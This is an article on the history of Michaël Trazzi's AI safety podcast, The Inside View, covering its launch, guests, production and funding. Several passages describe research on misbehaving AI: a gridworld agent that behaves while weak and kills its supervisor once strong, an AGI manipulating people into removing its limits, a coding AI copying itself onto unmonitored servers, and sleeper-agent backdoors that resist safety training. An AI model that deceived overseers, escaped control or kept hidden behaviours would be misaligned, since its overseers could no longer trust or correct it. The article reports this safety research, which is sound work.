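# The Inside View: how Michaël Trazzi's AI safety podcast began, was paid for and stopped

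## Trazzi's AI safety work before the podcast, and the launch in 2021

*The Inside View* is an interview podcast about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. Michaël Trazzi started it in April 2021 and hosts it. The guests include machine learning researchers, forecasters and people who work on AI policy. Many of them work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Trazzi lists 52 entries in the podcast's audio feed.

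The podcast's name comes from forecasting. On the show's website, Trazzi quotes the first definition that Google offered, in which an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the problem, and an outside view is a prediction based on how similar past cases turned out. A couple planning a new kitchen take an inside view if they add up the days for plumbing, tiling and cupboards and arrive at three weeks. They take an outside view if they ask five neighbours how long their kitchens took, hear that most needed two months, and expect the same. With AI, an inside view might start from how neural networks learn and what they still get wrong, while an outside view might start from how long earlier technologies took to spread. An inside view is hard to judge without knowing the reasoning behind it, which a long interview can bring out.

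The show's goal, according to its website, is to be a place where people "discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI". Trazzi also invites guests who are less worried about AI. One later guest, McGill University doctoral student Breandan Considine, was far more optimistic about AI than most alignment researchers. In the episode notes, Trazzi disagreed with many of Considine's assumptions but explained the invitation by saying that people in AI with different inside views should talk to each other so that they can coordinate better.

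### Safety research, 2018 to 2021

Trazzi had been writing about AI safety for almost three years when the show began, often on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI risk. One post from July 2018, *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, presents a small program. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* page defines the term as a hypothetical event in which an advanced AI pretends to be aligned while it is weak, then turns on humanity once it is powerful enough to pursue its true objective without risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In January 2016 Stuart Armstrong sketched a toy version on LessWrong, with characters from the video game *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past*. Other people had since written simulations of a treacherous turn, but in none of them did the AI kill its supervisor, so Trazzi decided to build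 Armstrong's version as working code.

The program is a grid on which a software agent controls Link, the hero of the game. The agent gains a point for every heart Link picks up. Link can earn hearts by putting a crystal into a hole, which is what the Shopkeeper, the stand-in for a human supervisor, wants. Link can also kill the Shopkeeper and switch on a heart machine. This is wireheading, where an agent takes its reward directly and skips the task. The agent loses 100 points for trying the machine while the Shopkeeper is alive, 10 for shooting the Shopkeeper without killing him, 1 for shooting at nothing or stepping off the map, and 0.1 for any other action. Every episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, Link has a simple bow that kills the Shopkeeper half the time, and for the last 100 he has a "bow of light" that always kills him.

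To maximize its reward, the agent should kill the Shopkeeper only with the bow of light. With the simple bow, Link fails on average once before each kill, so he loses about 10 points to reach a heart worth 1. The map resets after every heart, so he would take that loss each time. With the bow of light, he loses only a tenth of a point per kill. Trazzi trained the agent with a form of tabular Q-learning, according to the code in *gym-alttp-gridworld*. The program keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will lead to in each situation, and corrects the estimates as it plays. Over the first 1,000 episodes, the agent learned to collect hearts with the crystal and gradually found that it could kill the Shopkeeper. After 2,000, it did both in every episode, delivering crystals until step 100 and killing the Shopkeeper from then on.

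Trazzi acknowledged the demonstration's limits in the post. The agent could see which bow it held, and the penalties forced it to behave while the supervisor was a threat, so it had neither modelled the supervisor nor concealed any intentions. One reader liked having code that made the worry concrete, but wanted the agent's abilities to grow by themselves and wanted it to turn on its supervisor at the first opportunity, without thousands of rehearsals. Another argued that an agent that must misbehave many times to learn when misbehaviour works is closer to what the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls the "sordid stumble", where an AI with bad values gives itself away before it can deceive anyone. Trazzi agreed that a real treacherous turn requires prior knowledge of how overseers react, but said he could not include such knowledge in the program. In a more sympathetic reply, a reader suggested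 thinking of the first 1,999 episodes as taking place in Link's head.

The critics had the stronger argument, because LessWrong's definition requires the deception to work before the AI has been caught at it, and Link was caught constantly during training. The gridworld is still useful as a narrower demonstration that an ordinary learning rule with no built-in concept of deceit will produce good behaviour while the agent is weak and bad behaviour while it is strong, if the rewards favour that. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Armstrong's and Trazzi's posts with the initial background and motivation for its experiments, and extends Trazzi's table-based training to agents that run on neural networks.

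In August 2018 Trazzi, then at Sorbonne Université in Paris, published a paper with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) begins with tricks that programmers use to make machines seem human, such as giving chatbots typing errors, making video game enemies miss their first shot, and having Google's telephone assistant say "uh". The paper calls an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match what a human can do. It proposes limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, in this way so that it never becomes much more capable than the people in charge of it.

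Some of the limits are in the hardware. The paper puts the brain's storage at no more than 10^15 bits, assuming one bit per synapse, but recommends giving an AGI far less. It counts anything above 10 gigabytes as unsafe, because that is roughly enough to hold the compressed text of English Wikipedia. Working memory should hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory, and decisions should take longer the more uncertain the choice is, as they do in people. Other limits are in the software. Designers should forbid the system to rewrite its own code, and might also encrypt that code. They should also consider building in human biases, of which the paper lists 14. An AGI with the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, would be bad at plotting a takeover. One with the spotlight effect would overestimate how many people were watching and so behave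 the same with or without supervision. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also want the system to keep logs of its processes that it cannot erase, so that supervisors can spot a treacherous turn coming.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue, in terms of computational complexity, that specifying human limits completely is at least as hard as building a human-level AI. A full specification would require knowing which questions a person could answer in a given time and what answers the person would probably give. A machine with that knowledge could pass any Turing test, the test in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Designers would therefore have to make do with rough caps. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also concede in their conclusion that an AI under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent at all, that preventing self-improvement may prove very difficult, and that the design offers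 no route to a safe superintelligence. Their answer to the worry that the AGI might talk someone into removing its limits is also weak. They reply that a system of at most human intelligence would not be manipulative enough to do so, yet people of ordinary intelligence often talk each other into unwise things.

The two returned to the subject in 2020 with an article in the journal *Patterns*, "Artificial Stupidity: Data We Need to Make Machines Our Equals", which Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) cites. By the end of that year, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) treated artificial stupidity as a separate paradigm of AI safety and classed it as "substrate-dependent" because it tunes the machine's hardware to match the human brain.

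Trazzi's other LessWrong posts from these years include a summary of the Human-Aligned AI Summer School and a review of Yampolskiy's collection *AI Safety and Security*, both from August 2018, and "An Increasingly Manipulative Newsfeed" from July 2019. "What will GPT-4 be incapable of?" is from April 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released the model. The gridworld post hints at his later approach as an interviewer. In it, he compares Bostrom's expectation of a treacherous turn with Goertzel's expectation of a stumble, and calls for richer simulations to find out which is more likely.

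### The launch

The first entry, dated 25 April 2021, is titled "Does the world really need another podcast?", and in it Trazzi answers the questions. Its notes include a question that begins "Why call your podcast superintellige...", which suggests that the show, or at least the plan for it, first had a name based on the word "superintelligence". If so, the name soon changed. By the first days of May, Trazzi had posted *Announcing the Inside View Podcast* on LessWrong.

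Readers there wanted to know what the show was for, and Trazzi's longest reply, dated 4 May, is the fullest early statement of its purpose. Trazzi wanted to "dig why people have those inside views about the future", and was not much interested in forecasting AI timelines for its own sake. Trazzi expected that some of those reasons would be bad and could be refuted in conversation, while others would rest on real evidence that the person had absorbed but never put into words. Trazzi wanted guests from different fields who could each add something to the general picture of technological progress. Trazzi had already recorded a three-hour conversation with someone who had entered robotics competitions, and had scheduled one with a neuroscience student turned machine learning engineer.

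Trazzi acknowledged that other shows already discussed alignment research rigorously. Daniel Filan had launched AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020 to talk with researchers about their papers, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had podcasts that covered much of the same material. The reason to start another was that it would take little extra work. Trazzi would be having these conversations at conferences anyway, and recording them would let listeners judge the arguments for themselves.

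The sharpest objection in the announcement's comments came from a reader who wrote summaries for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. The reader disliked getting information by ear and did not expect to cover the show without transcripts. Even transcripts would probably not change that, the reader added, because timelines were not a great interest either. Trazzi replied that an hour of talk takes an hour to record, or two counting the guest's time, whereas writing the same material from scratch would take four to ten times as long as saying it. He also described conversation as a kind of collaborative writing in which the other person points out flaws in the reasoning on the spot. He agreed that a few paragraphs could summarise an hour's podcast, but said that people listen while they cook or run and need some repetition because they are only half paying attention.

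This answers the objection that talking is a wasteful way to write. It does less for people who won't listen at all. Transcripts would help them, and Trazzi said these were "definitely on the roadmap". A commenter with interviewing experience said the transcription company Rev charged $1.25 a minute for a somewhat inaccurate text. Correcting it took about as long as the recording for a speaker with a standard native accent, and about twice as long for one with a foreign accent. On 1 June, in the comments on another podcaster's post, *Curated Conversations with Brilliant Rationalists*, Trazzi used these figures to estimate a cost of roughly $100 an episode, made up of $75 for an hour of audio plus pay for the corrections. That leaves about $25 for one to two hours of careful work, so the estimate is low unless the host makes the corrections unpaid.

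A reader found even $100 "shockingly cheap". The reader argued that anyone who expects hundreds of people to spend an hour each on a recording should pay for a transcript, since search engines can find it, foreigners can follow it more easily, and most people read faster than they listen. Trazzi was trying out YouTube's free automatic subtitles as an alternative. Among entries 2 to 8 in his episode notes for *The Inside View*, which cover the rest of 2021, only the fourth links to a transcript.

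One reader had a smaller complaint, about having spent ten minutes on Spotify and Google Podcasts looking for the show's feed address. Trazzi posted it in reply. When someone asked for the show on Stitcher, another podcast app, he submitted it there.

### The eight entries of 2021

The guests of that first year fit the aim Trazzi described in May, to gather people from different fields, better than they fit the goal now on the website. Of the seven entries after the first, two are clearly about alignment. Entry 2 was with Connor Leahy, co-founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that builds open language models. Leahy explained why OpenAI's language model GPT-3 already counts as AGI under some definitions, and he and Trazzi discussed whether anyone could yet make progress by working on alignment directly. Entry 3 was with Evan Hubinger, who had worked at OpenAI and at the Machine Intelligence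 Research Institute. It was the most technical entry of the year and the closest to the subjects AXRP covers, with long discussions of how fast AI might take off and of the danger that a trained system ends up with goals of its own.

Entry 7 was the first on economics. Trazzi knew Phil Trammell, a doctoral student at Oxford, and had read the literature review that Trammell wrote with Anton Korinek on economic growth under transformative AI. Trazzi turned the review into about 30 diagrams for the episode, and the conversation goes through them for more than two hours. It starts with what GDP is and builds up to models in which AI replaces human labour partly or completely, or speeds up research. People who only listened missed a good deal, as they did with entry 5, in which the Berkeley student Charlie Snell explained how OpenAI's DALL-E makes images from text and went through slides of art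 that people had made with a related model, CLIP. Trazzi strongly recommends the video in his notes to that entry.

Slava Bobrov, the guest of entry 6, was a self-taught engineer who used signals from the body to control robotic limbs. Most of the questions came from Trazzi's Twitter followers or from a chat server on brain-computer interfaces that Trazzi had helped to set up. The questions began with the hardware and ended with whether a copy of someone's brain would still be that person. Entry 4, with Sav Sidorov, is the furthest from AI risk, and its notes list contrarianism, religion, university, robotics, psychedelics and beauty. Entry 8, with Sonia Joseph, a graduate student who applied machine learning to neuroscience, began with NFTs, the tradable digital certificates of ownership then in fashion. She and Trazzi later spent about 18 minutes on the limits of the orthogonality thesis,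 the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and about seven on the dangers of feedback loops.

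## How the show was made and released in 2022 and 2023

Trazzi released 36 of the podcast's 52 entries in 2022 and 2023. The table counts entries in the audio feed, the list of episodes that podcast apps receive.

| Year | Entries in the audio feed |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 21 |
| 2024 | 8 |
| Total | 52 |

Trazzi's own count for 2023 is more than twice as high. In a funding proposal from early 2024, he counted 49 video explainers and podcasts (Trazzi, 2024). The show's YouTube channel has many videos that he never added to the feed. One, from spring 2023, is an interview with *Machine Learning Street Talk*, another AI podcast.

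The feed has also changed. In April 2024, Trazzi's host page still had an entry with Nina Rimsky, a software engineer at Stripe who was working on AI deception, between entries dated 16 and 19 July 2023. Later lists omit it. Including it would bring the count for 2023 to 22 and the total to 53. Trazzi's page on Apple Podcasts also omits an April 2024 interview that other apps carry.

### The turn to AI

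The first two entries of 2022 covered topics as varied as those of the year before. Emil Wallner, a resident at Google's Arts & Culture Lab, explained how he had built a machine learning computer for €25,000. Peter Wildeford, who co-led the research non-profit Rethink Priorities, talked about forecasting, including the probability of a nuclear strike on London. Wildeford's entry was the tenth and the last that Trazzi numbered. From May 2022 until the end of 2023, every entry was about AI.

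The change began with Ethan Caballero, a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, who was known for publicising a sweatshirt with the slogan "scale is all you need". He worked on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as its builders add computing power, data or parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). In the transcript of his episode, *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he explained that researchers could already predict "upstream" performance, such as how well GPT-3 guesses the next word. They wanted to predict "downstream" performance, or results on the tasks people care about. He thought of capabilities as downstream abilities that improve steadily with scale, and of alignment as qualities that may improve for a while and then get worse, such as how well people can interpret or control a model. His median date for AGI was 2040, and he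 expected whoever found the best way to pay for supercomputers to win the race.

Trazzi's next two guests disputed the slogan. Blake Richards, an assistant professor at McGill University, had drawn more likes than Caballero when people on Twitter asked who was the edgiest person at Mila, and Trazzi joked that the interview would "re-establish the truth". Trazzi collected the main quotations in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Richards did not think AGI was a coherent concept. He cited the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm can beat all others on every possible task. He conceded that no proof covers the narrower set of tasks people actually want done, but suspected that no system could manage all of those either. He therefore thought an AI that was very good at writing AI code would produce better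 coders, but saw no reason for it to become better at everything else. He also pointed out that GPT-3 and DALL-E had needed new designs as well as scale. He would change his mind if larger models, with the same architecture and the same kind of training data, stopped doing silly things however hard people probed them.

One reader of the post agreed with almost all of this but did not see why it should make anyone less worried. The reader argued that a coding AI would not need to be good at manipulating people, because it could break into poorly monitored servers and run copies of itself there. This is a good reply, since Richards had argued only that a single system would not be good at everything, and a system can do a lot of damage without being good at everything.

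Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, then criticized what he called "scaling maximalism". He said that scaling curves for language models measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so nobody can simply extend them to human intelligence. He added that even the latest models had needed small changes to their architecture or to how their builders fed them data. It would give him pause if much bigger versions of existing models reached human level on the hardest benchmarks of the day with minimal changes.

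Trazzi disagreed with both men on many points. In the Richards post he wrote that he wanted to learn which arguments machine learning researchers accept, and eventually to find what would convince them to take existential risk seriously. A reader objected that the better reason to talk to sceptics is that they may be right. Trazzi answered that he had already learned from such conversations where alignment arguments might be wrong or overconfident. In the interviews, though, he leaned towards his first aim, since he asked both guests what would change their minds.

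After Millière, Trazzi interviewed people who worked on AI risk. Connor Leahy, the show's first guest, returned to talk about Conjecture, his new alignment company. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, explained why he was not very optimistic about humanity's survival. Ethan Perez of the AI company Anthropic discussed with Trazzi why alignment is needed rather than scale. Perez was running the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which language models get worse as they grow. In an earlier episode, Ethan Caballero had described all alignment problems as inverse scaling problems.

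In September 2022 the show turned to AI governance. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI discussed AI policy, and Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, talked about slowing AI down and about her surveys of AI experts. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge described his workshops, in which participants play the roles of governments and companies as powerful AI arrives, and his centre announced the episode on its site. The next guest, Irina Rish of the Université de Montréal, spent almost 19 minutes explaining why she did not want to slow AI progress.

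This mixture continued in 2023, and guests' estimates of the danger differed widely. Grace had put the chance of AI destroying the world at 7%. Curtis Huebner, the head of alignment at EleutherAI, put the probability of doom at 90% and thought AGI was four or five years away. Christoph Schuhmann had co-founded LAION, the non-profit behind a free dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images, and thought regulating generative models would lead nowhere. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher and cognitive scientist, had recently debated existential risk with Leahy. Trazzi found the debate too short and continued it with Bach for almost three hours.

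Trazzi recommends three guests from 2023 in *About* for people who want to hear about alignment research. Collin Burns had found a way to recover the knowledge in a language model without relying on its output, David Krueger ran an alignment group at Cambridge, and Neel Nanda studied the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind. For governance, he recommends Avin, Grace and Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development who appeared on the show in January 2024.

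### Bursts and gaps

Trazzi never kept to a weekly or monthly schedule. Between 19 August and 23 September 2022 he released seven entries, the first with Miles and the last with Avin, totalling more than 12 hours of conversation. Over the next 15 weeks he released only two, the interview with Rish and a 23-minute return appearance by Caballero on 3 November.

In January 2023 Trazzi released three long interviews in eleven days. Krueger's appeared on the 7th, Victoria Krakovna's on the 12th and Burns's on the 17th, and together they last more than seven hours. Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, went through three of her recent LessWrong posts. Trazzi's feed then had no new entries for 102 days, followed by five between 29 April and 9 May. The last was an experiment, a four-minute explanation of a LessWrong post in which Richard Ngo proposes judging an AI by how long human experts would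 need to match it.

The busiest stretch by number of entries came after another 58 days without a release. Trazzi had set himself a "one video a day" challenge for July 2023, though he admitted on the 19th that he had missed some days. The feed has six entries for that month, or seven with Rimsky's, and four more by 11 August. The Bach interview followed four weeks later, on 8 September. Nanda's came out on the 21st, and a four-minute video on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's views about "doom" on the 29th. The next entry came 102 days later, in January 2024.

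The number of entries is a poor guide to how much Trazzi produced, because their lengths vary widely. The six interviews from 24 July to 11 August 2023 last 99 minutes in total, less than the interview with Krakovna alone. One of the six, with Tony Wang on beating superhuman Go programs, lasts three minutes. The 21 entries from 2023 total almost 24 hours, and the three from January make up about 30% of that.

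### How Trazzi made an episode

Trazzi was the only person on the team. He prepared, recorded and edited the interviews and published the transcripts. Friends sometimes appeared on camera for him. Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila, interviewed Schuhmann and helped with the *Machine Learning Street Talk* video. Chan then appeared in his own episode, an unplanned conversation with the researcher Max Kaufmann about how to test language models for dangerous behaviour.

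Many of the questions came from Twitter. They take up about 25 minutes of the Anderljung episode. David Bau, who studies how language models store facts, answered six of them in the last third of a 24-minute interview, including one about where the Eiffel Tower really is. Bau had co-written a paper on editing a model's weights so that it places the tower in Rome. For the Bach episode, Trazzi also collected questions on Reddit.

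Most entries have an outline with a timestamp for each topic. In early 2022 the headings were short labels such as "AGI race, funding, supercomputers". By that autumn many were complete claims. Avin's episode has more than 40 headings, including "Regulations Need To Happen Before The Explosion, Not After". A reader could follow much of the argument from the outline without listening, then jump to the parts that mattered.

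Trazzi also kept his promise about transcripts, at least for a time. Only one guest's entry from 2021 links to a transcript, but 14 of the 15 entries from 2022 do, according to his episode notes. In 2023, 13 of 21 do. The challenge seems to be the main reason for the drop, since only the interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel has a link among the seven entries from 19 July to 11 August. Some of these conversations were short, but the 77-minute one with Aran Komatsuzaki has no link either.

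Trazzi often filmed where researchers already were. At Mila, he recorded a series called "Scale Is All You Need change my mind", in which he put Caballero's slogan to people at the institute. Breandan Considine, the McGill student whose optimism Trazzi did not share, was about to leave when they started and wore his cycling helmet for most of the interview, which lasted about two hours. Trazzi had not prepared for such a long conversation and his camera's battery ran out, so he filled part of the YouTube version with AI-generated footage of Considine, with Considine's consent. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, he put to people the claim that the existential risk from AI is greater than 10%, and he interviewed Schuhmann there. He recorded several of the short episodes of summer 2023 at ICML, another large conference, including interviews with the Berkeley doctoral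 students Alexander Pan and Erik Jones, each about a paper accepted there.

Trazzi recorded interviews at such meetings faster than one person could edit them. In June 2022 he interviewed Komatsuzaki, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech and lead researcher at EleutherAI, whom Caballero had named as an influence on his thinking about scale. Trazzi put off the editing, then got busy with a run of in-person interviews, and eventually the recording seemed too old to publish. He released it on 19 July 2023 because the daily challenge gave him a reason to. When he watched it again, he was interested to see how excited Komatsuzaki had been about InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, whose methods were later used in ChatGPT.

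Other interviews were also released late. Siméon Campos, the founder of the organisation SaferAI, recorded his episode in October 2022, and Trazzi released it on 29 April 2023 with a warning that it referred to older AI systems. Schuhmann's interview, from a conference that takes place around the start of December, came out two days after Campos's. The long gap between releases in early 2023 was therefore partly due to a delay in editing, and the burst that ended it included episodes recorded months earlier. Delays hurt this show more than most because guests were predicting where AI was going, and some of their predictions had come true or failed by the time anyone heard them. Rimsky's recording came out much faster. Trazzi met her at a party, liked her explanation of AI deception, and had a recording of it online within days.

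### Audience

Most episodes had between 500 and 1,000 plays, Trazzi reported in early 2024, counting a play as a download or more than a minute of listening. He named three popular episodes:

| Guest | Plays | YouTube views |
|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| Robert Miles | 1,300 | 35,000 |
| Connor Leahy | 1,200 | 16,000 |

For all three, far more people clicked on the video than played the audio. The ratio was about 27 to one for Miles, who already had his own YouTube audience. Neither count measures how many people finished a conversation of two or three hours. The five explainers Trazzi had made by then drew between 1,000 and 5,000 views each, so a video of a few minutes did not always reach more people than a long interview.

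Trazzi posted these figures on the website Manifund to raise money. Austin Chen, one of its co-founders, thought the guests were good but had misgivings about the "low-ish view counts on Youtube". Kunvar Thaman, who had heard almost every episode from 2022 and 2023, blamed the marketing and doubted that production quality was the obstacle. He suggested that Trazzi ask more established podcasters for advice.

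## The 2024 plan for 52 videos, and who paid for the show

On 9 January 2024, Trazzi published "Podcast Retrospective and Next Steps", the first new entry in the podcast feed in more than three months. It runs for an hour and three minutes, and its notes contain only a link to the YouTube version. A written plan followed within weeks on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public.

### The proposal

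Trazzi proposed to publish 52 videos about AI alignment, one a week for a year. Some would be interviews, which he would prepare, record, edit and transcribe. The others would be explainers, for which he would read alignment papers and write scripts. He asked for $40,000, or about $769 a video. The money would pay his salary and the taxes on it, and the full sum would also cover travel to interviews and some outside help.

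Trazzi would accept as little as $500 and make videos in proportion to what he received. Half the full amount would pay for 26 videos, and $500 for about two-thirds of one. This way he wouldn't owe a year's work for a fraction of the pay, and donors could see the price of a video. With less than the full amount, he would mostly interview people remotely.

The target was only three more videos than Trazzi counted for 2023. He had published five in the previous six weeks, a pace that would give about 43 in 2024. If he had kept up that pace without funding, the full $40,000 would have added nine videos at more than $4,400 each. The better argument for the grant is that he was doing the work for very little money and could not be expected to keep up that pace. A salary might have kept the show going.

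Trazzi named two risks. He tended to underestimate how long a good video takes, which could force him to make fewer, and he had overcommitted his time to other personal priorities.

### What donors thought of it

Several of the first commenters already knew the show well. Emil Wallner, a former guest who also paid for the show through Patreon, praised Trazzi's dedication. Cameron Holmes had been a patron since the beginning and had heard or watched most of the episodes and explainers. Holmes had come to alignment as an outsider and credited the show with explaining the field's main ideas and the state of the research, beyond what Robert Miles's videos had covered. Holmes thought it could help other people enter the field in the same way.

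Austin Chen, the Manifund co-founder, had not listened to the show much, but gave a token amount to help the project reach its $500 minimum. Chen liked the guests, the editing and the transcripts, and was impressed that Trazzi had kept going. Two recent guests also had ties to Manifund, where Evan Hubinger had a budget to give away and Holly Elmore had received a grant. Chen saw the low view counts as a weakness, was unsure whether the videos had helped anyone, and wanted more testimonials like Holmes's.

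In one comment, Kunvar Thaman reported recommending many of the episodes to other people, ranked the show with *Machine Learning Street Talk* and Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and said it was most useful to people starting out in AI safety. Thaman then gave $500, also calling it a token.

These comments are good evidence that the show helped a few committed listeners, but weak evidence about everyone else, because people who had tried an episode and given up had little reason to visit a fundraising page. Trazzi could have given donors a better test by setting a target for what the videos would do for viewers, but his proposal had a target only for the number of videos. Later in 2024, he reviewed a proposal for a YouTube channel on AI governance and told its creator that the goals were not quantifiable. He suggested choosing a date and a number in advance, either of views or of people who rated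 the videos above 8 out of 10, and treating a miss as a sign that the creator was a poor fit for the work.

### Where the money came from

Trazzi's Manifund account lists every gift and payout. Other people's donations to the 52-video project add up to $13,769. Three entries of $500 from Trazzi's own account bring the total to $15,269. The payouts can be matched to them as follows:

| Paid out to Trazzi | Of which from others | Of which from his own account |
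|---|---|---|
| $8,022 | $8,022 | $0 |
| $150 | $150 | $0 |
| $6,087 | $5,587 | $500 |
| $1,010, as part of a payout of $53,510 | $10 | $1,000 |
| **$15,269** | **$13,769** | **$1,500** |

The $53,510 in the last row was almost entirely for a later project, Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. When he withdrew the money, the account held $52,500 in gifts to the documentary. The other $1,010 equals a late $10 gift to the podcast plus two of the $500 entries.

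Of the $13,769, $4,000 was meant for the documentary rather than the podcast. Ryan Kidd gave it as a regrant, which is a grant from a budget that a donor has given someone else to distribute. He wrote that it was to cover the documentary's minimal costs, and Trazzi later counted it as documentary money. Without it, the show received $9,769 from others, 71% of it in two gifts of $5,000 and $1,942. Of the 18 gifts, 11 were for $50 or less.

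The three entries from Trazzi's own account were probably a single gift. Only $600 had gone into the account for him to give away. He gave $100 of it to six other projects, which left $500, enough for one of the three entries. The account ended up $899 overdrawn, which is the $1,000 for the other two entries minus $101 in tips. Most likely, the site recorded one gift three times and paid out all three. If that gift is counted once, the show received $10,269, about a quarter of what Trazzi had asked for.

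The $600 almost certainly came from a community funding round in August 2024. An anonymous donor had provided $200,000 for projects in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024), participants would give away half of it. Each would get $100, plus another $100 for each of several kinds of involvement, such as organising an EA group or having used Manifund before that month, up to $800. They could fund their own projects if they disclosed it in a comment. The six other projects Trazzi gave money to were all in the round. His $500 gift to himself was therefore within the rules, and the money probably came from the anonymous donor.

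Manifund used the other $100,000 to match the donations, by a method called quadratic funding. According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, which names *The Inside View* among its examples of eligible podcasts, a project's match is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with many small donors therefore gets more than one with a few large donors. For example, three gifts of $50 and one of $11 reached Trazzi's project between the $600 deposit and the match. If they came from four people, they count as

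(√50 + √50 + √50 + √11)² ≈ 602,

while one gift of $161, the same total, would count as only 161.

The podcast still got little from the pool. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists a match of $331 for the 52-video project. Thirty of the 54 projects received more, led by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, with $24,628. *Doom Debates*, another show about AI risk, received $308. The round may have funded more of the small gifts than the four in the example. Five others, including ones of $600 and $385, came in shortly before the deposit and could have been from participants who had claimed their money earlier. Even if all five were, the round brought the show at most about $2,100, including Trazzi's own $500. Most of the show's money had arrived before the round began.

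### Patreon

Trazzi also received about $100 a month from 16 supporters on Patreon, a website where audiences pay creators monthly. That is about $1,200 a year, enough for one and a half videos at the price in his proposal. In return, patrons could see some material early, including a raw version of the Joscha Bach interview about three weeks before Trazzi released the edited one.

In August 2023 Trazzi thanked 15 patrons by name in his episode notes. Three of them had been guests on the show: Wallner, Jesse Hoogland and Vincent Weisser.

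On his website, Trazzi invites support through Manifund, PayPal, Patreon or cryptocurrency. He does not mention a grant to the podcast from a foundation or fund, either there or in the proposal.

### What Trazzi made with it

At $769 a video, $10,269 pays for about 13 videos. Trazzi made at least 26, the number he had offered for $20,000. In an August 2024 update, he reported a popular video from March called "2024: the age of AGI", an interview with Ethan Perez that he had edited in April, 23 videos from a run of daily uploads in May and June, and an interview with Owain Evans that was about to come out.

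Eight of the 23 videos were paper walkthroughs, in which Trazzi explained one research paper without a guest. Three covered the Full Takeoff Model, which estimates how quickly AI could take over human work. Others covered Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models, the case for keeping powerful AIs under control, and how developers could justify claiming that an advanced system is safe.

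The last two walkthroughs were about sleeper agents, which are language models with a hidden bad behaviour that safety training fails to remove. Trazzi also made a four-part series on sleeper agents, apparently the four animated explainers in his count. He had interviewed Hubinger about this research in February.

He also published a highlight from a conversation with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, and videos on his own earlier coding projects about alignment, on mental health for people who work on AI risk, and on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. The remaining seven or so of the 23 are probably from a series in which he talked to an AI therapist every day for a week. In it, he compared two voice services, Vapi and Hume, and two language models, Claude Opus and GPT-4o. He described the series as about AI's impact, and it is the furthest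 of the 23 from the alignment explainers he had promised. Without it, he had still published about 19 videos since March, well above 13.

Donors therefore got more videos than they had paid for, but most were walkthroughs, which are cheaper to make because they need no guest, travel or scheduling. The proposal priced a walkthrough the same as a two-hour interview with a transcript, so Trazzi could raise his count by making more walkthroughs.

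Few of these videos reached people who followed the show in a podcast app. The feed has eight entries for the year:

| Date in 2024 | Entry | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Podcast retrospective | 1 h 3 min |
| 22 January | Holly Elmore | 1 h 40 min |
| 27 January | Jeffrey Ladish, recorded in January 2023 | 33 min |
| 12 February | Evan Hubinger | 52 min |
| 20 February | Emil Wallner | 1 h 42 min |
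| 9 April | Ethan Perez, interviewed by others | 36 min |
| 17 May | Adam Gleave, from another podcast, plus Nathan Labenz | 2 h 16 min |
| 23 August | Owain Evans | 2 h 15 min |

The eight entries last almost 11 hours, but Trazzi's new interviews account for only about seven of those hours. One entry is a conversation about AI and cyberwarfare that Trazzi had held a year earlier, in a live audio session on Twitter, with Ladish, the head of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems could do in an attack. Trazzi released it late because he had only just learned how to download such recordings. He cut parts of it and said in the notes that most of the arguments still held. In another entry, Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research and Henry Sleight of the Astra Fellowship, rather than Trazzi, asked Perez how he chooses research projects.

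The May entry is mostly Labenz's interview with Gleave, the founder of FAR AI, about weaknesses in the tools OpenAI offered to developers building on GPT-4. Trazzi's own conversation with Labenz fills the last 39 minutes, and moves from biological weapons to why Labenz wants people to adopt AI quickly but also wants a pause in scaling it up.

The four full interviews Trazzi did himself are closer to the show's original aim of finding out why people believe what they do about AI. He asked Elmore, who was running the PauseAI movement's US branch, what would persuade the head of an AI company to stop and whether the US could pause without China. Elmore's interview is the only entry of the year that he had to delete and upload again, because of sound problems.

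He went through the sleeper agents experiments in detail with Hubinger, whose team had searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and trained the model against them. This sometimes made the hidden behaviour more robust, which Hubinger had found the most surprising result.

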